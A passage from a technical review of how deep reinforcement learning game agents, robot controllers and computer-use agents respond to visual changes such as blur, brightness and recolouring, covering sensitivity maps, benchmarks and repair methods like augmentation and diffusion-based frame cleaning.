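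To predict how much each image change would shift a model's answers, Bucarelli and colleagues calculated how far the change overlapped with the frequencies in the model's attention pattern. The measure had limited success. In their four main tests, the correlation between the overlap and the shift in answers was between 0.26 and 0.42, which accounts for about 7 to 17 percent of the variation. They describe the attention measure as correlational.

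For game-playing policies, the link between the lower-frequency perturbations and the failures under brightness changes is also only a correlation. A tester could examine this link by repeating Yin and colleagues' wave experiment in a game. They would add one wave to every frame, play full games, and repeat this at each frequency for several standard and adversarially trained networks.

The waves must all have the same l2 size. On an 84-by-84 frame, most waves that swing 10 grey levels above and below the original have an l2 size of 594, the same as brightening every pixel by about 7 levels. The explanation would be strongly supported if the defended policies lost more than the standard ones at low frequencies and less at high frequencies.

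### A simple map of sensitive pixels

Frequency describes the kind of pattern that affects a policy, but not where on the screen the policy is vulnerable. In the 2021 study, Korkmaz looked for vulnerable locations by turning pixels black one at a time. If the altered frame makes the policy choose a worse action, the pixel's score is the difference between the values of the original and new actions, both measured on the original frame. If the choice stays the same, the score is zero.

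In RoadRunner, the standard policy was most vulnerable in a part of the screen that the agent cannot reach, which suggests that irrelevant pixels could change its decisions. In BankHeist, the standard policy was sensitive around the fuel gauge, which is relevant because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

Korkmaz measured how widely the vulnerability was spread by dividing the sum of the scores by their Euclidean length. The square of this ratio gives an effective number of equally vulnerable pixels:

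| Game | Standard policy | Adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The adversarially trained policies had far fewer sensitive pixels by this measure. That doesn't make them more fragile overall, because the ratio ignores the size of the scores. The method also changes some pixels more than others. Blackening a pixel in Pong's ball changes it by 236 levels, while blackening a background pixel changes it by 87. Blackening a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so the method can't measure sensitivity there.

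### The 2024 sensitivity map

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the one-pixel test with a map that combines gradients from many frames. The procedure has four steps:

1. Play several games and save the visited frames. Korkmaz used ten episodes.
2. For each frame, compute the same gradient as in the fast gradient attack, that of −log p(a\*), where p(a\*) is the probability of the preferred action. Call it g.
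3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get the matrix g gᵀ, and average these matrices over all n frames: L = (1/n) × Σ g gᵀ.
4. Find the eigenvector of L with the largest eigenvalue. Call it G.

The matrix L in step 3 records which pixels tend to influence the decision together. For any direction z of length 1, zᵀLz equals the average of (z · g)² over the frames. G is the direction that maximizes this average, so it is the single pattern of pixel changes that best matches the policy's sensitive directions across the games. It has one number per pixel, so a tester can display it as an image.

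For an 84-by-84 frame, L has almost 50 million entries, but the tester doesn't need to store it. The program starts with a random z, replaces it with the average of (g · z) × g, and rescales it to length 1. It repeats the last two steps until z stops changing. The final z is normally G.

Squaring gives large gradients extra weight, so a frame whose gradient is ten times as long as another's counts a hundred times as much. Gradients tend to be larger when the top actions are nearly tied, so a few such frames can dominate the map.

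The overall sign of G has no meaning, because −G satisfies the same definition. Korkmaz's map for normal Pong frames highlights the strip where the agent's paddle moves, with positive values in the centre and negative ones at the border. With compressed frames, the map highlights a similar area with the signs reversed, but this reversal is not a difference in the policy.

### The feature correlation quotient

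To compare two sets of frames, Korkmaz uses the feature correlation quotient:

Λ(S′, S) = (G′ᵀ L G′) / (Gᵀ L G)

Here L and G come from a set S of normal frames, and G′ is the map from another set S′. The numerator measures how well G′ captures the policy's sensitivity on the normal frames. It can't be negative because it is an average of squares, and it can't exceed the denominator because G is the best possible direction for those frames, so the quotient lies between 0 and 1.

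A policy that sees only two pixels might have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1) on two frames. For a unit direction (a, b), the average squared match is 2a² + 0.5b². This is largest for the original map, (1, 0), where it equals 2. If the changed run's map is (0.6, 0.8), the match is 1.04, and dividing by 2 gives a quotient of 0.52. A map of (0, 1), at right angles to the original, still has a quotient of 0.25 because the policy is also somewhat sensitive in that direction.

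Two runs without any image change can also produce different maps, since the games unfold differently. Korkmaz therefore played a second set of unchanged games and used its quotient as a baseline. These are the results:

| Frames in the second run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (baseline) | 0.992 | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.493 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.868 | 0.310 | 0.437 | 0.168 |
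| Compression | 0.906 | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.493 |
| Rotation | 0.138 | 0.295 | 0.335 | 0.136 |
| Perspective | 0.301 | 0.172 | 0.331 | 0.428 |
| Blur | 0.266 | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.085 |

Similar quotients can indicate different amounts of change because baselines differ between games. The quotient of 0.428 for perspective in Pong is 87 percent of that game's baseline, so the sensitivity pattern barely changed. For compression in BankHeist, the quotient of 0.388 is less than half of the baseline, which indicates a large shift.

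In Pong, the result under compression matches the baseline to four decimal places. The maps look alike, but a match this exact could also be a copying error.

### What a low quotient means

A low quotient shows that the policy's main sensitive direction has shifted, not that the policy plays badly. In the 2023 tests, compression lowered the Pong score to −19.4 and perspective to −20.9, but in the 2024 tests neither moved the quotient far from its baseline. The policy can lose nearly every point while remaining sensitive to much the same pixels. The 2024 paper doesn't report scores beside the quotients, so this comparison assumes that both sets of tests used similar policies and similar strengths of image change.

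The quotient can also fall for reasons mostly unrelated to a new weakness. Rotating or shifting the frame moves every object, so the sensitive pixels move too, even if the policy still responds to the same paddle. A tester can undo the rotation or shift on the map before calculating the quotient. If the quotient returns to the baseline, the policy was still responding to the same objects.

A failing policy also visits different states. If it misses every ball in Pong, its saved frames will contain more lost points and fewer long rallies, and the map may change for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, the tester can apply the image change to frames saved from normal games and compute the gradients on those. The original and altered frames then show the same game situations, so any remaining drop comes from the image change.

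Attacks alter the map by very different amounts. The Carlini and Wagner attack lowered the quotient to 0.041 in Pong but only to 0.950 in Freeway.

Korkmaz also mapped adversarially trained policies and found their sensitivity concentrated in small, separate areas, away from those of the standard policies. The Fourier spectra of these maps were more evenly spread, partly because any pattern confined to a few pixels mathematically contains many frequencies. This result doesn't clearly confirm the 2021 finding of a shift to lower frequencies.

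The length of the gradient also varied more from frame to frame for the adversarially trained policies in RoadRunner and Freeway. Korkmaz calls this "extreme instability", but the plots use standardised gradients, which show how much the sensitivity varies, not its average level.

A tester has to compare a sensitivity map with scores to find out whether it explains failures. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares Breakout agents' attention patterns with the reward they lose after a colour change, either to the bricks or to the score display and the wall above, with a similar number of altered pixels in each case. The same design would suit Korkmaz's map. If the map locates a weakness, altering the pixels it highlights should lower the score more than altering equally many pixels elsewhere by the same amount.

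## Failure patterns in other games and agents

Most of the failures described so far come from Korkmaz's Atari policies or from tests that reuse Korkmaz's image changes. Since 2024, other groups have found similar failures in a purpose-built platform game, recoloured Atari games and robots. Their results confirm that a policy's performance can collapse when only the image changes, but differ on which changes reduce performance most.

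### One visual factor at a time

Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench to find out which parts of the picture a policy depends on. The game is a side-scrolling platformer in which the agent sees a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and can move left, move right and jump. It earns reward for reaching new ground and loses reward for jumping, for standing still and for each time step. Every game lasts a fixed number of steps, and the agent succeeds if it travels 490 units, compared with about 500 for an optimal run.

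The benchmark has 34 pairs of settings. The two settings in a pair differ in one visual parameter, such as hue or background colour, but have the same physics and rewards. A network trains under the first setting and then plays under both. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO networks per pair, each for 25 million steps.

They also prove what such a comparison isolates. Let O(o | s) be the probability that the game shows image o in state s, and π(a | o) the probability that the policy takes action a when it sees that image. The agent then behaves as if it followed

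π_eff(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) × O(o | s), summed over all images o.

Suppose a policy at the edge of a cliff jumps 95 percent of the time against a black background and 30 percent of the time against a purple one. Changing the background from black to purple then has the same effect as replacing the policy with one that jumps 30 percent of the time there. The proof covers policies that respond only to the current image, as these did. For it to cover an Atari agent with a four-frame stack, the state s would have to include the last few frames.

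The table gives the average results for each type of change.

| What changed | Pairs | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Distance lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, contrast, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 83 | 11 | 12 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82 | 16 | 21 |
| Colour of the level | 1 | 86 | 32 | 4 |
| Background | 10 | 90 | 42 | 30 |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81 | 56 | 4 |
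| Appearance of the agent's character | 5 | 76 | 60 | 2 |

The average for background changes combines two very different groups. In five of the ten pairs, the networks had trained only on a plain black background, so nothing in training taught them to ignore the background, and they lost more than 90 percent of their success on any other. In the remaining five, they had trained on several colours or on background images and lost less than 20 percent. For example, purple, lime and indigo backgrounds cut success from 90 to 1 percent after training on black, but only from 80 to 65 percent after training on red, green and blue.

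Distracting objects did the most harm when they looked like the agent's character. Adding characters of 27 other kinds left success at 80 percent, while adding seven shapes identical to the agent's cut it from 75 to 6 percent. Changing the agent's character itself did less harm; turning a teal circle pink lowered success from 99 to 85 percent.

The brightness filter cut success from 90 to 4 percent and the contrast filter cut it from 94 to 8 percent, in agreement with Korkmaz's results for both. Removing all colour cut it from 100 to 2 percent. Atari agents usually see grey frames, so they could not fail in that way. None of the 34 pairs tests blur, compression, rotation or shifting, so the benchmark neither supports nor contradicts Korkmaz's findings on those.

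The ranking of the six types also depends on how Cherepanov and colleagues picked the pairs. They first tried many settings on the same kind of PPO network, then kept a selection that ranged from harmless to severe. Each filter has only one strength, and some are harsh, such as noise with a standard deviation of 100. Testing each filter at several strengths might produce a different order, and Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating theirs as universal.

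Results also vary widely between networks. Several pairs have a training success of 90 percent with a standard error of 10, which is what nine networks that always succeed and one that never does would produce. In the nine filter pairs, all networks were trained without filters, yet average success on the unaltered game ranged from 60 to 100 percent.

### Moving forward without finishing

In many of these tests the agent kept running and jumping but fell short of the goal. With all colour removed, the networks still covered 436 units on average, or 89 percent of the required distance, yet almost never succeeded. Darkening the edges of the picture reduced the distance covered by 2 percent but cut the success rate from 80 to 16 percent.

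The success threshold explains part of this, because it is so close to the length of an optimal run that a few badly timed jumps can turn a success into a failure. Cherepanov and colleagues may also have widened the contrast by recording each network's best distance and best success rate from any point in training, since the two may come from different points.

Networks that finish only 11 percent of games under the filters do worse than the agent mentioned earlier, which ignores the screen, always runs right and jumps, and finishes 59 percent. Their failures are therefore more than near misses of a strict target. The altered picture seems to trigger wrong actions as well as hide useful information.

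### Altering the game and altering the frame

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of modified Atari games. The original source code is not public, so they change the games by overwriting the emulator's memory while it runs. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and setting them to one shared value makes the cars drive in a column.

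Both edits change the memory, but only the second changes how the game plays. Black cars move and collide as before, so the right action in each situation is the same. Recolouring is therefore comparable to the image changes in a stress test, even though it happens before the emulator draws the frame. HackAtari can also swap colours in the finished picture without changing the memory, but this runs more slowly.

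A change to the game itself needs a different interpretation, because it can remove the agent's usual way of scoring. In Kangaroo, the player guides a mother kangaroo to her joey and can earn points by punching monkeys on the way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. Agents that had averaged between 6,200 and 14,300 points then scored between 0 and 81, because they had learned to fight rather than to reach the joey. This is a serious flaw, but the test does not show how the agents would cope with a blurred or brighter screen.

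### Recoloured Atari games

The 2025 study covers 17 games and about 30 variations. It tests DQN, three of its variants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the agent playing in parallel. All the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The table gives scores before and after the main colour changes for three of the six methods. The last column covers PPO agents that receive maps of the objects' positions instead of the picture.

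| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with object maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 97 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 371 → 390 |
| Breakout: all bricks turned red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 371 → 372 |
| Freeway: all cars turned black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 33 |
| Riverraid: new colour scheme | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 7,990 → 8,042 |

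Changing a few pixels can do more damage than changing many. Recolouring the paddle and ball in Breakout made PPO collapse, but recolouring the wall of bricks, which changes far more of the screen, did not. In Riverraid, every tested method scored below random play (1,476 points) when the game was recoloured. Korkmaz's image changes also pushed a Riverraid policy below random play.

The object-map agents serve as a control. Their scores barely moved, which confirms that the recoloured games were no harder to play. But these agents never receive the picture, so their scores do not show that the objects were still easy to see. The other agents usually receive grey frames, where two objects with different colours can have nearly the same grey value. The Freeway results in the 2024 paper are a more direct check. A PPO policy's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when every car had the same colour, but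 networks trained on that version reached 32.7, so the recoloured frames evidently still held everything a network needed to play well.

### What the human comparison adds

Delfosse and colleagues also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the variation for 15. People's scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in BankHeist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, which coped best of the methods that play from pixels, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

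In Freeway with all the cars stopped, people's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0. This is good evidence that people adapt to easier games and these agents do not. People always played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a doubled score in the same amount of time.

The human results are much weaker evidence about colour changes. Only a few of the 15 variations changed the appearance alone, and in two of those, people scored close to random play even before the change. In Boxing, where random play scores 1.5, they averaged −2.8 in the ordinary game and −0.9 after the recolouring. In Breakout, where random play scores 1.3, they averaged 8.4 before and 10.3 after. A stable score near the level of random play doesn't show that a skilled player would be unaffected. More practice, or experienced players,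 would give a fairer test.

### The opponent's paddle as a shortcut

The clearest case of a policy relying on the wrong cue comes from Pong, where the opponent's paddle reveals the ball's height. To test whether agents use this cue, Delfosse and colleagues created a "lazy enemy" that stands still after returning the ball. Their program writes the opponent's old position back into memory at each step while the ball is moving towards the agent.

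The lazy enemy is no better than the original opponent, but PPO's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against it. PPO networks trained against the lazy enemy reached 18.1, so the modified game is just as winnable. In the 2025 study, PPO and all four DQN-family methods started with scores between 5 and 20 and dropped to between −13 and −18, while IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6.

Blurring or brightening the frames would probably not have revealed this shortcut, because lazy-enemy Pong keeps every object's usual shape and colour and changes only the relation between the ball and the opponent's paddle. A map of important pixels would not have revealed it either. For agents with this weakness, such maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible strategy. They show which pixels affect the decision but not how the policy uses them.

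The shortcut also makes the effect of blur in Pong harder to interpret. Korkmaz's policy lost every point on blurred frames, although a policy that reads the ball's height from the opponent's paddle might still play well when blur erases the ball. The policy probably needed the ball for something else, such as timing, or the blur disrupted the paddle cue as well.

### Differences between training algorithms

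Two policies with similar scores can depend on different parts of the screen. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this in Breakout for A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates a range of possible returns rather than only the average. All four used the same network design except for the output layers.

The measurement uses 50 saved frames with every object labeled. For each frame, layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the network's output and assigns each pixel a share of the responsibility for it. An object's share of the network's "attention" is the sum of its pixels' shares. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60 percent of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN, but about 20 percent in A2C and PPO.

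When the bricks changed colour, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their reward, while A2C and PPO lost almost none. The control change, which altered the score display and the wall above, had no measurable effect on any of the four. Skill doesn't explain the difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400 on the normal game, as A2C and PPO did. The study attributes part of DQN and QR-DQN's extra attention to the bricks to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that they learn from.

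DQN does not always collapse when the bricks are recoloured. In the recoloured Atari table, it scored 123 with normal bricks and 144 with all of them red, and only i-DQN among the DQN family lost more than half of its score. The choice of colour may be the reason, since Breakout's top row of bricks is already red, so the network may have seen that shade in training. The DQN networks also came from different sources, which could also explain the difference.

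Methods that learn a policy directly also did better in the 2018 noise test by Such and colleagues, described earlier, but the result is hard to interpret because the algorithms' scores without noise differed. The test covered seven algorithms, and the direct methods included two that evolve networks by mutation and selection.

PPO's results since then do not support a simple ranking. It withstood recoloured bricks in both studies but collapsed in Boxing, in Riverraid and when Breakout's paddle and ball turned red. IMPALA often did better, but the study describes its network as more complex than the others, so the advantage may come from the network rather than the learning method. To separate these effects, a tester would have to train the same network with each method and apply the same colours.

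### Robots and computer-use agents

The game-playing networks above learned everything from one game. Newer robot controllers, called vision-language-action models, start from a large model already trained on images and text. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with 19 image corruptions from ImageNet-C, including blur, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks, averaged over 18 of the corruptions.

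| Model | Parameters (billions) | Clean (%) | Severity 3 (%) | Severity 4 (%) | Severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 | 69.6 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 98.4 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| π0.5 | 3 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 88.4 | 76.4 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 | 96.8 | 71.0 | 44.1 | 29.3 |

Large models are not always robust. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are the same size, but at severity 5 OpenVLA failed almost every task, while OpenVLA-OFT still completed more than half. The smallest model in the table also did far better than OpenVLA. Differences in training evidently matter more here than the number of parameters.

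Gaussian blur was especially damaging, cutting VLA-Adapter's success from 96.8 to 28.0 percent at severity 3 and to zero at severity 4. The effect depended strongly on the task, as it did on the game in Atari. On LIBERO-Goal, another set of tasks with the same simulator, the model kept 87.6 percent at severity 3 and 72.6 percent at severity 4. A zero under strong blur, like a Pong score without a visible ball, needs a check of whether a person could still do the task from those pictures.

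Compression and brightness changes did much less harm than blur, at least to StableVLA, a version of VLA-Adapter that Fu and colleagues designed to resist corruption. At the highest severity on LIBERO-Object, it succeeded in 97.4 percent of attempts with JPEG compression and 98.4 percent with altered brightness, but only 2.4 percent with Gaussian blur. Its training included mild random colour changes, which probably helped with brightness. JPEG compression did more harm on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts up to five tasks in a row. The average number completed fell from 4.17 to 1.50.

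The failures also occurred on a physical two-armed robot. Fu and colleagues blurred its camera images before passing them to the model, π0.5. Across four tasks, the model's success rate fell by 17 to 33 percentage points with blur and by 60 to 63 with random noise. Each setting had only ten trials, so small differences between tasks mean little.

Computer-use agents, which read the screen and then click and type, have different weaknesses. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine everyday disturbances to 369 desktop tasks. None was blur or compression, and the closest were a change of screen resolution, stray marks and subtitles. Under these, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes clicked beside its target. Unlike a game policy, which picks from a short list of actions, such an agent has to give an exact position on the screen, so a small error in reading the image can make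 it miss a button.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, on web pages and phone apps modified with 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups, delays and larger fonts. Some of these change what the agent has to do as well as what it sees, as an edit to an Atari game's memory can. Each agent had three attempts at a task, and the share of tasks with at least one success fell by between 13.8 and 78.6 percent.

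Counting the best of three attempts understates the damage to a single attempt. If an agent's chance of success per attempt falls from 50 to 20 percent, a relative drop of 60 percent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts falls from 87.5 to 48.8 percent, a relative drop of 44 percent. Even when the agents succeeded in both the undisturbed and disturbed versions, they took noticeably different steps in the disturbed one. Two undisturbed runs can also differ, so a tester would need to compare undisturbed runs with each other before attributing the differences to the disturbance.

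## Repairing a policy and testing it again

If a policy fails on blurred or brightened frames, a developer can train it further on such frames, clean each frame before the policy receives it, or replace the frame with a simpler image. All three repairs have worked in some tests, but many of those tests used the same kinds of change that the repair was designed to handle, so a high score is often poor evidence of how the policy handles other changes.

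### Training on altered frames

Data augmentation means altering the training images at random. *VIGOR* (2026) traces the technique's history in reinforcement learning to methods such as RAD and DrQ. It reports that random crops and colour changes helped agents generalise in RAD's comparison of several alterations, and that DrQ used random shifts.

A random shift adds a border around the frame, then cuts out a frame of the original size at a random position. With a 4-pixel border, the picture can move up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible positions. A random crop cuts away part of the frame's edge. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes cropping as a change to the borders that leaves central objects alone. But in Pong, the agent's paddle sits about 9 pixels from the edge of an 84-by-84 frame, so a large crop would remove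 it.

Random overlay is much harsher. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) gives the formula

new frame = (1 − α) × frame + α × photograph,

where the program picks the photograph at random from a large collection. With α = 0.5, Pong's ball is only about 75 grey levels brighter than the background instead of 149, and the photograph adds variations of up to 127 levels. Augmentation also has a price in training time. *DeGuV* (2025) points out that it enlarges the range of inputs a network has to handle, so the network needs more experience to learn the same game.

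### Why altered frames can destabilise Q-learning

A Q-network learns by moving its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next frame. If the program alters s′ as well as s, the target changes with each random alteration. The formula takes the largest action value, so this noise also raises the target on average.

Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and each alteration independently moves each estimate up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1.1 three times out of four and 0.9 otherwise, so it averages 1.05, which is 0.05 too high. This excess enters the targets for earlier frames. If nothing corrects it and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the error grows to 0.05 × 0.99/0.01, or 4.95, nearly five times the true value.

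A method called SVEA avoids this source of error. According to *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), SVEA alters the frame used for the estimate but not the one used for the target. The network then learns to give an altered frame the value calculated from a clean one.

Training on altered frames doesn't help if the alteration removes information the policy needs. If a blur erases Pong's ball, frames with values of 0.8 and −0.6 may look identical, and the network can only learn a value in between. A developer should check that the game is still playable from the training frames, as a tester does with the test frames.

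*Now You See That* (2026) describes DrAC, which penalizes a policy for behaving differently on altered versions of the same frame. This penalty resembles SA-DQN's, but uses ordinary image changes in place of the lp ball.

### Changes missing from the training

Most of the recent evidence on unfamiliar changes comes from robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) measured the gap in performance between normal and altered scenes. Random colour changes during training reduced the gap to 0.1 for plain changes in lighting, but it was still 0.33 under shadows and fell only from 0.6 to 0.55 for distracting objects and new backgrounds. Similarly, after training with mild colour changes, the StableVLA robot controller described earlier coped with altered brightness but not with strong blur.

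Augmentation sometimes helps policies handle changes it did not include. *ReShoot* (2026) used a generative model to redraw recorded demonstrations with a different appearance while keeping the robot's movements the same. Policies trained on the redrawn versions also coped better with new camera angles and sensor noise, which the redrawing had not deliberately altered. Under colour changes missing from the original recordings, they succeeded 42.9 percent of the time on one real robot and 47.5 percent on another. They still failed more than half the time, but this is a large improvement on policies that a single colour change could break.

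None of these experiments tested an Atari policy with Korkmaz's six changes. A developer who trains a DQN on brighter frames can reasonably expect it to handle brightness better, but has little basis for predicting how it will handle rotation.

### Cleaning frames with a diffusion model

DMBP, the defence mentioned in earlier sections, leaves the policy as it is and cleans the observation first. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, designed it for lists of measurements, such as a robot's joint positions, and Sun and colleagues applied it to Atari frames. It works as follows:

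1. Take a clean observation x₀ from ordinary play and mix it with random noise ε: x = √ᾱ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε. The number ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains.
2. Train a network to predict ε from x, the agent's last action and the preceding observations.
3. During play, treat the altered observation as x, remove the predicted noise in several small steps and pass the result to the policy.
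4. Store the cleaned observation as part of the history for the next step.

Solving the formula in step 1 for x₀ gives the estimate of the clean observation:

x₀ ≈ [x − √(1 − ᾱ) × predicted ε] / √ᾱ

For example, if ᾱ is 0.64, a pixel with a clean value of 0.5 and noise of 0.5 has a noisy value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Predicting the noise correctly recovers the clean value of 0.5, while predicting 0.4 gives 0.575.

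Step 4 can cause mistakes to build up. If the model puts the ball in the wrong place once, the next reconstruction uses an incorrect history. Yang and Xu therefore trained the network on several steps in a row, feeding its own reconstructions back in and summing the errors across those steps.

Sun and colleagues trained DMBP's image model on clean frames, then tested it in Pong. The last column shows the results after they trained the model further on randomly rotated or shifted frames.

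| Change in Pong | Standard DQN | With DMBP | With DMBP after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 20 | not reported |
| Median blur | −21 | 20 | not reported |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | 14.6 | not reported |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | 17.8 | not reported |
| Rotation by 3 degrees | not reported | not reported | 20 |
| Shift by 2 pixels across, 1 down | not reported | not reported | 18.8 |

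The model's training data contained no brightened or blurred frames, so the first two results are good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar changes. Rotation may be harder because a slightly misplaced object still looks normal. A 1-degree tilt moves Pong's paddles by about 0.6 pixels, and a paddle can be at almost any height in a real game, so the model may not detect anything to correct.

The success with brightness does not carry over to every game. In the Freeway results given earlier, DMBP recovered less than half of the points the standard policy lost to brightness and contrast.

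There is no score at 3 degrees without the further training, so how much it contributed is unknown. The clean score after the further training is also missing, as are the brightness and blur scores, which the training could have lowered.

### Settings, speed and stronger attacks

A diffusion cleaner needs a rough estimate of how much noise to remove. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP's number of cleaning steps has to be set by hand for each type and strength of noise. The paper's comparison used the best result from a range of settings, but nobody can pick that setting in advance when the change is unknown.

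DP-DQN, a related method from Sun and Zheng's *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), has the same problem. It generates several cleaned versions of each frame and picks the action whose lowest value across them is highest. Sun and Zheng describe the method as independent of the attack's size and used one trained policy throughout, but in Pong the faster version's cleaning settings differed between attacks and between sizes of the same attack.

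Cleaning is also slow. In Pong, DP-DQN processed 6.6 frames a second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A faster version of DP-DQN, which compresses the cleaning into fewer steps, reached 93. An Atari agent that chooses an action on every fourth frame must make about 15 decisions a second to play in real time. On clean frames, the slower version scored 19.9 in Pong, close to the standard policy's 21, but 28.8 in Freeway, where the standard policy scored 34.

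Cleaning works very well against small pixel attacks. The PPO policy lost every Pong point under a one-grey-level attack, and DMBP brought its score back to 20.8. Sun and colleagues' repainting attack was far more damaging, lowering DMBP's Pong score to −0.6 while altering only 15 percent of the frames. A cleaner that looks for unrealistic frames has little to detect when the false frames are realistic.

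### Restoring or rejecting robot images

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) applied some of the same ideas to robotics in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*. They placed a restoration network called CRT between the camera and the robot's controller, and trained it on 48,660 pairs of clean and corrupted images. The training favored outputs that had small pixel errors, had high structural similarity to the clean images, and that a second network could not distinguish from clean images.

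The table shows success rates in percent. The controller π0.5 ran on the LIBERO-10 tasks, and the smaller SmolVLA ran on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks.

| Image | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 58 | 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 33 | 40.6 |
| Random noise | 87 | 79 | 27.6 | 34.6 |
| Black lines over 20 percent | 62 | 89 | 20 | 41.4 |
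| Black lines over 50 percent | 2 | 87 | 20.6 | 32.2 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 40 | 43.3 |

CRT helped π0.5 recover remarkably well from heavy lines, but worsened its results under random noise. It's doubtful that CRT is worth using on SmolVLA. It added about 10 points on average under corruption and took away 11 on clean images, so it would raise overall success only if more than half of the robot's attempts involved corrupted images. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile, but also suggest running CRT only when the system detects a corruption.

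The tests used types of corruption and tasks that CRT had been trained on. This matters especially for the black square, which erases the pixels it covers, so CRT has to fill them in from the rest of the image and from what it learned about those scenes. It might fail in a new kitchen or with an unfamiliar object. CRT is fast, though, taking only 10 to 50 milliseconds per image.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent that discards frames that look too strange. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. A filter encodes and rebuilds each incoming frame and measures the average error. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent ignores the frame and acts on the world model's prediction. Otherwise, it uses a cleaned-up version of the frame.

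In a simulated four-lane driving task, this agent scored highest under all five types of corruption tested, ahead of the unmodified agent, one with a median filter and one with a world model designed to suppress noise. Corrupting more of the frames generally did more harm than corrupting them more strongly, probably because the agent's predictions drift from reality until it accepts a real frame again.

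This filter would probably work poorly against a constant change such as Korkmaz's. If a tilted frame exceeds the threshold, nearly every frame will, and the agent will play almost entirely from predictions. If the tilt stays below the threshold, the filter won't reject anything. The filter is better suited to brief faults, such as glare that lasts for a few frames.

### Keeping only the objects

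OCCAM, the method introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, removes the background before the policy receives the frame. An object detector draws a box around each object, and the program blacks out everything else. "Object masks" keep the original pixels inside the boxes. "Binary masks" fill every box with white, which removes colour and texture. "Planes" put each category of object in a separate black-and-white image.

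PPO agents trained on the ordinary games with each kind of input, using three networks per game. These are some of the scores:

| Game | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Boxing, both players recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 | 99 |
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 526 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 555 | 352 | 531 | 108 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 150 | 323 | 541 | 527 |
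| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | −4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 |

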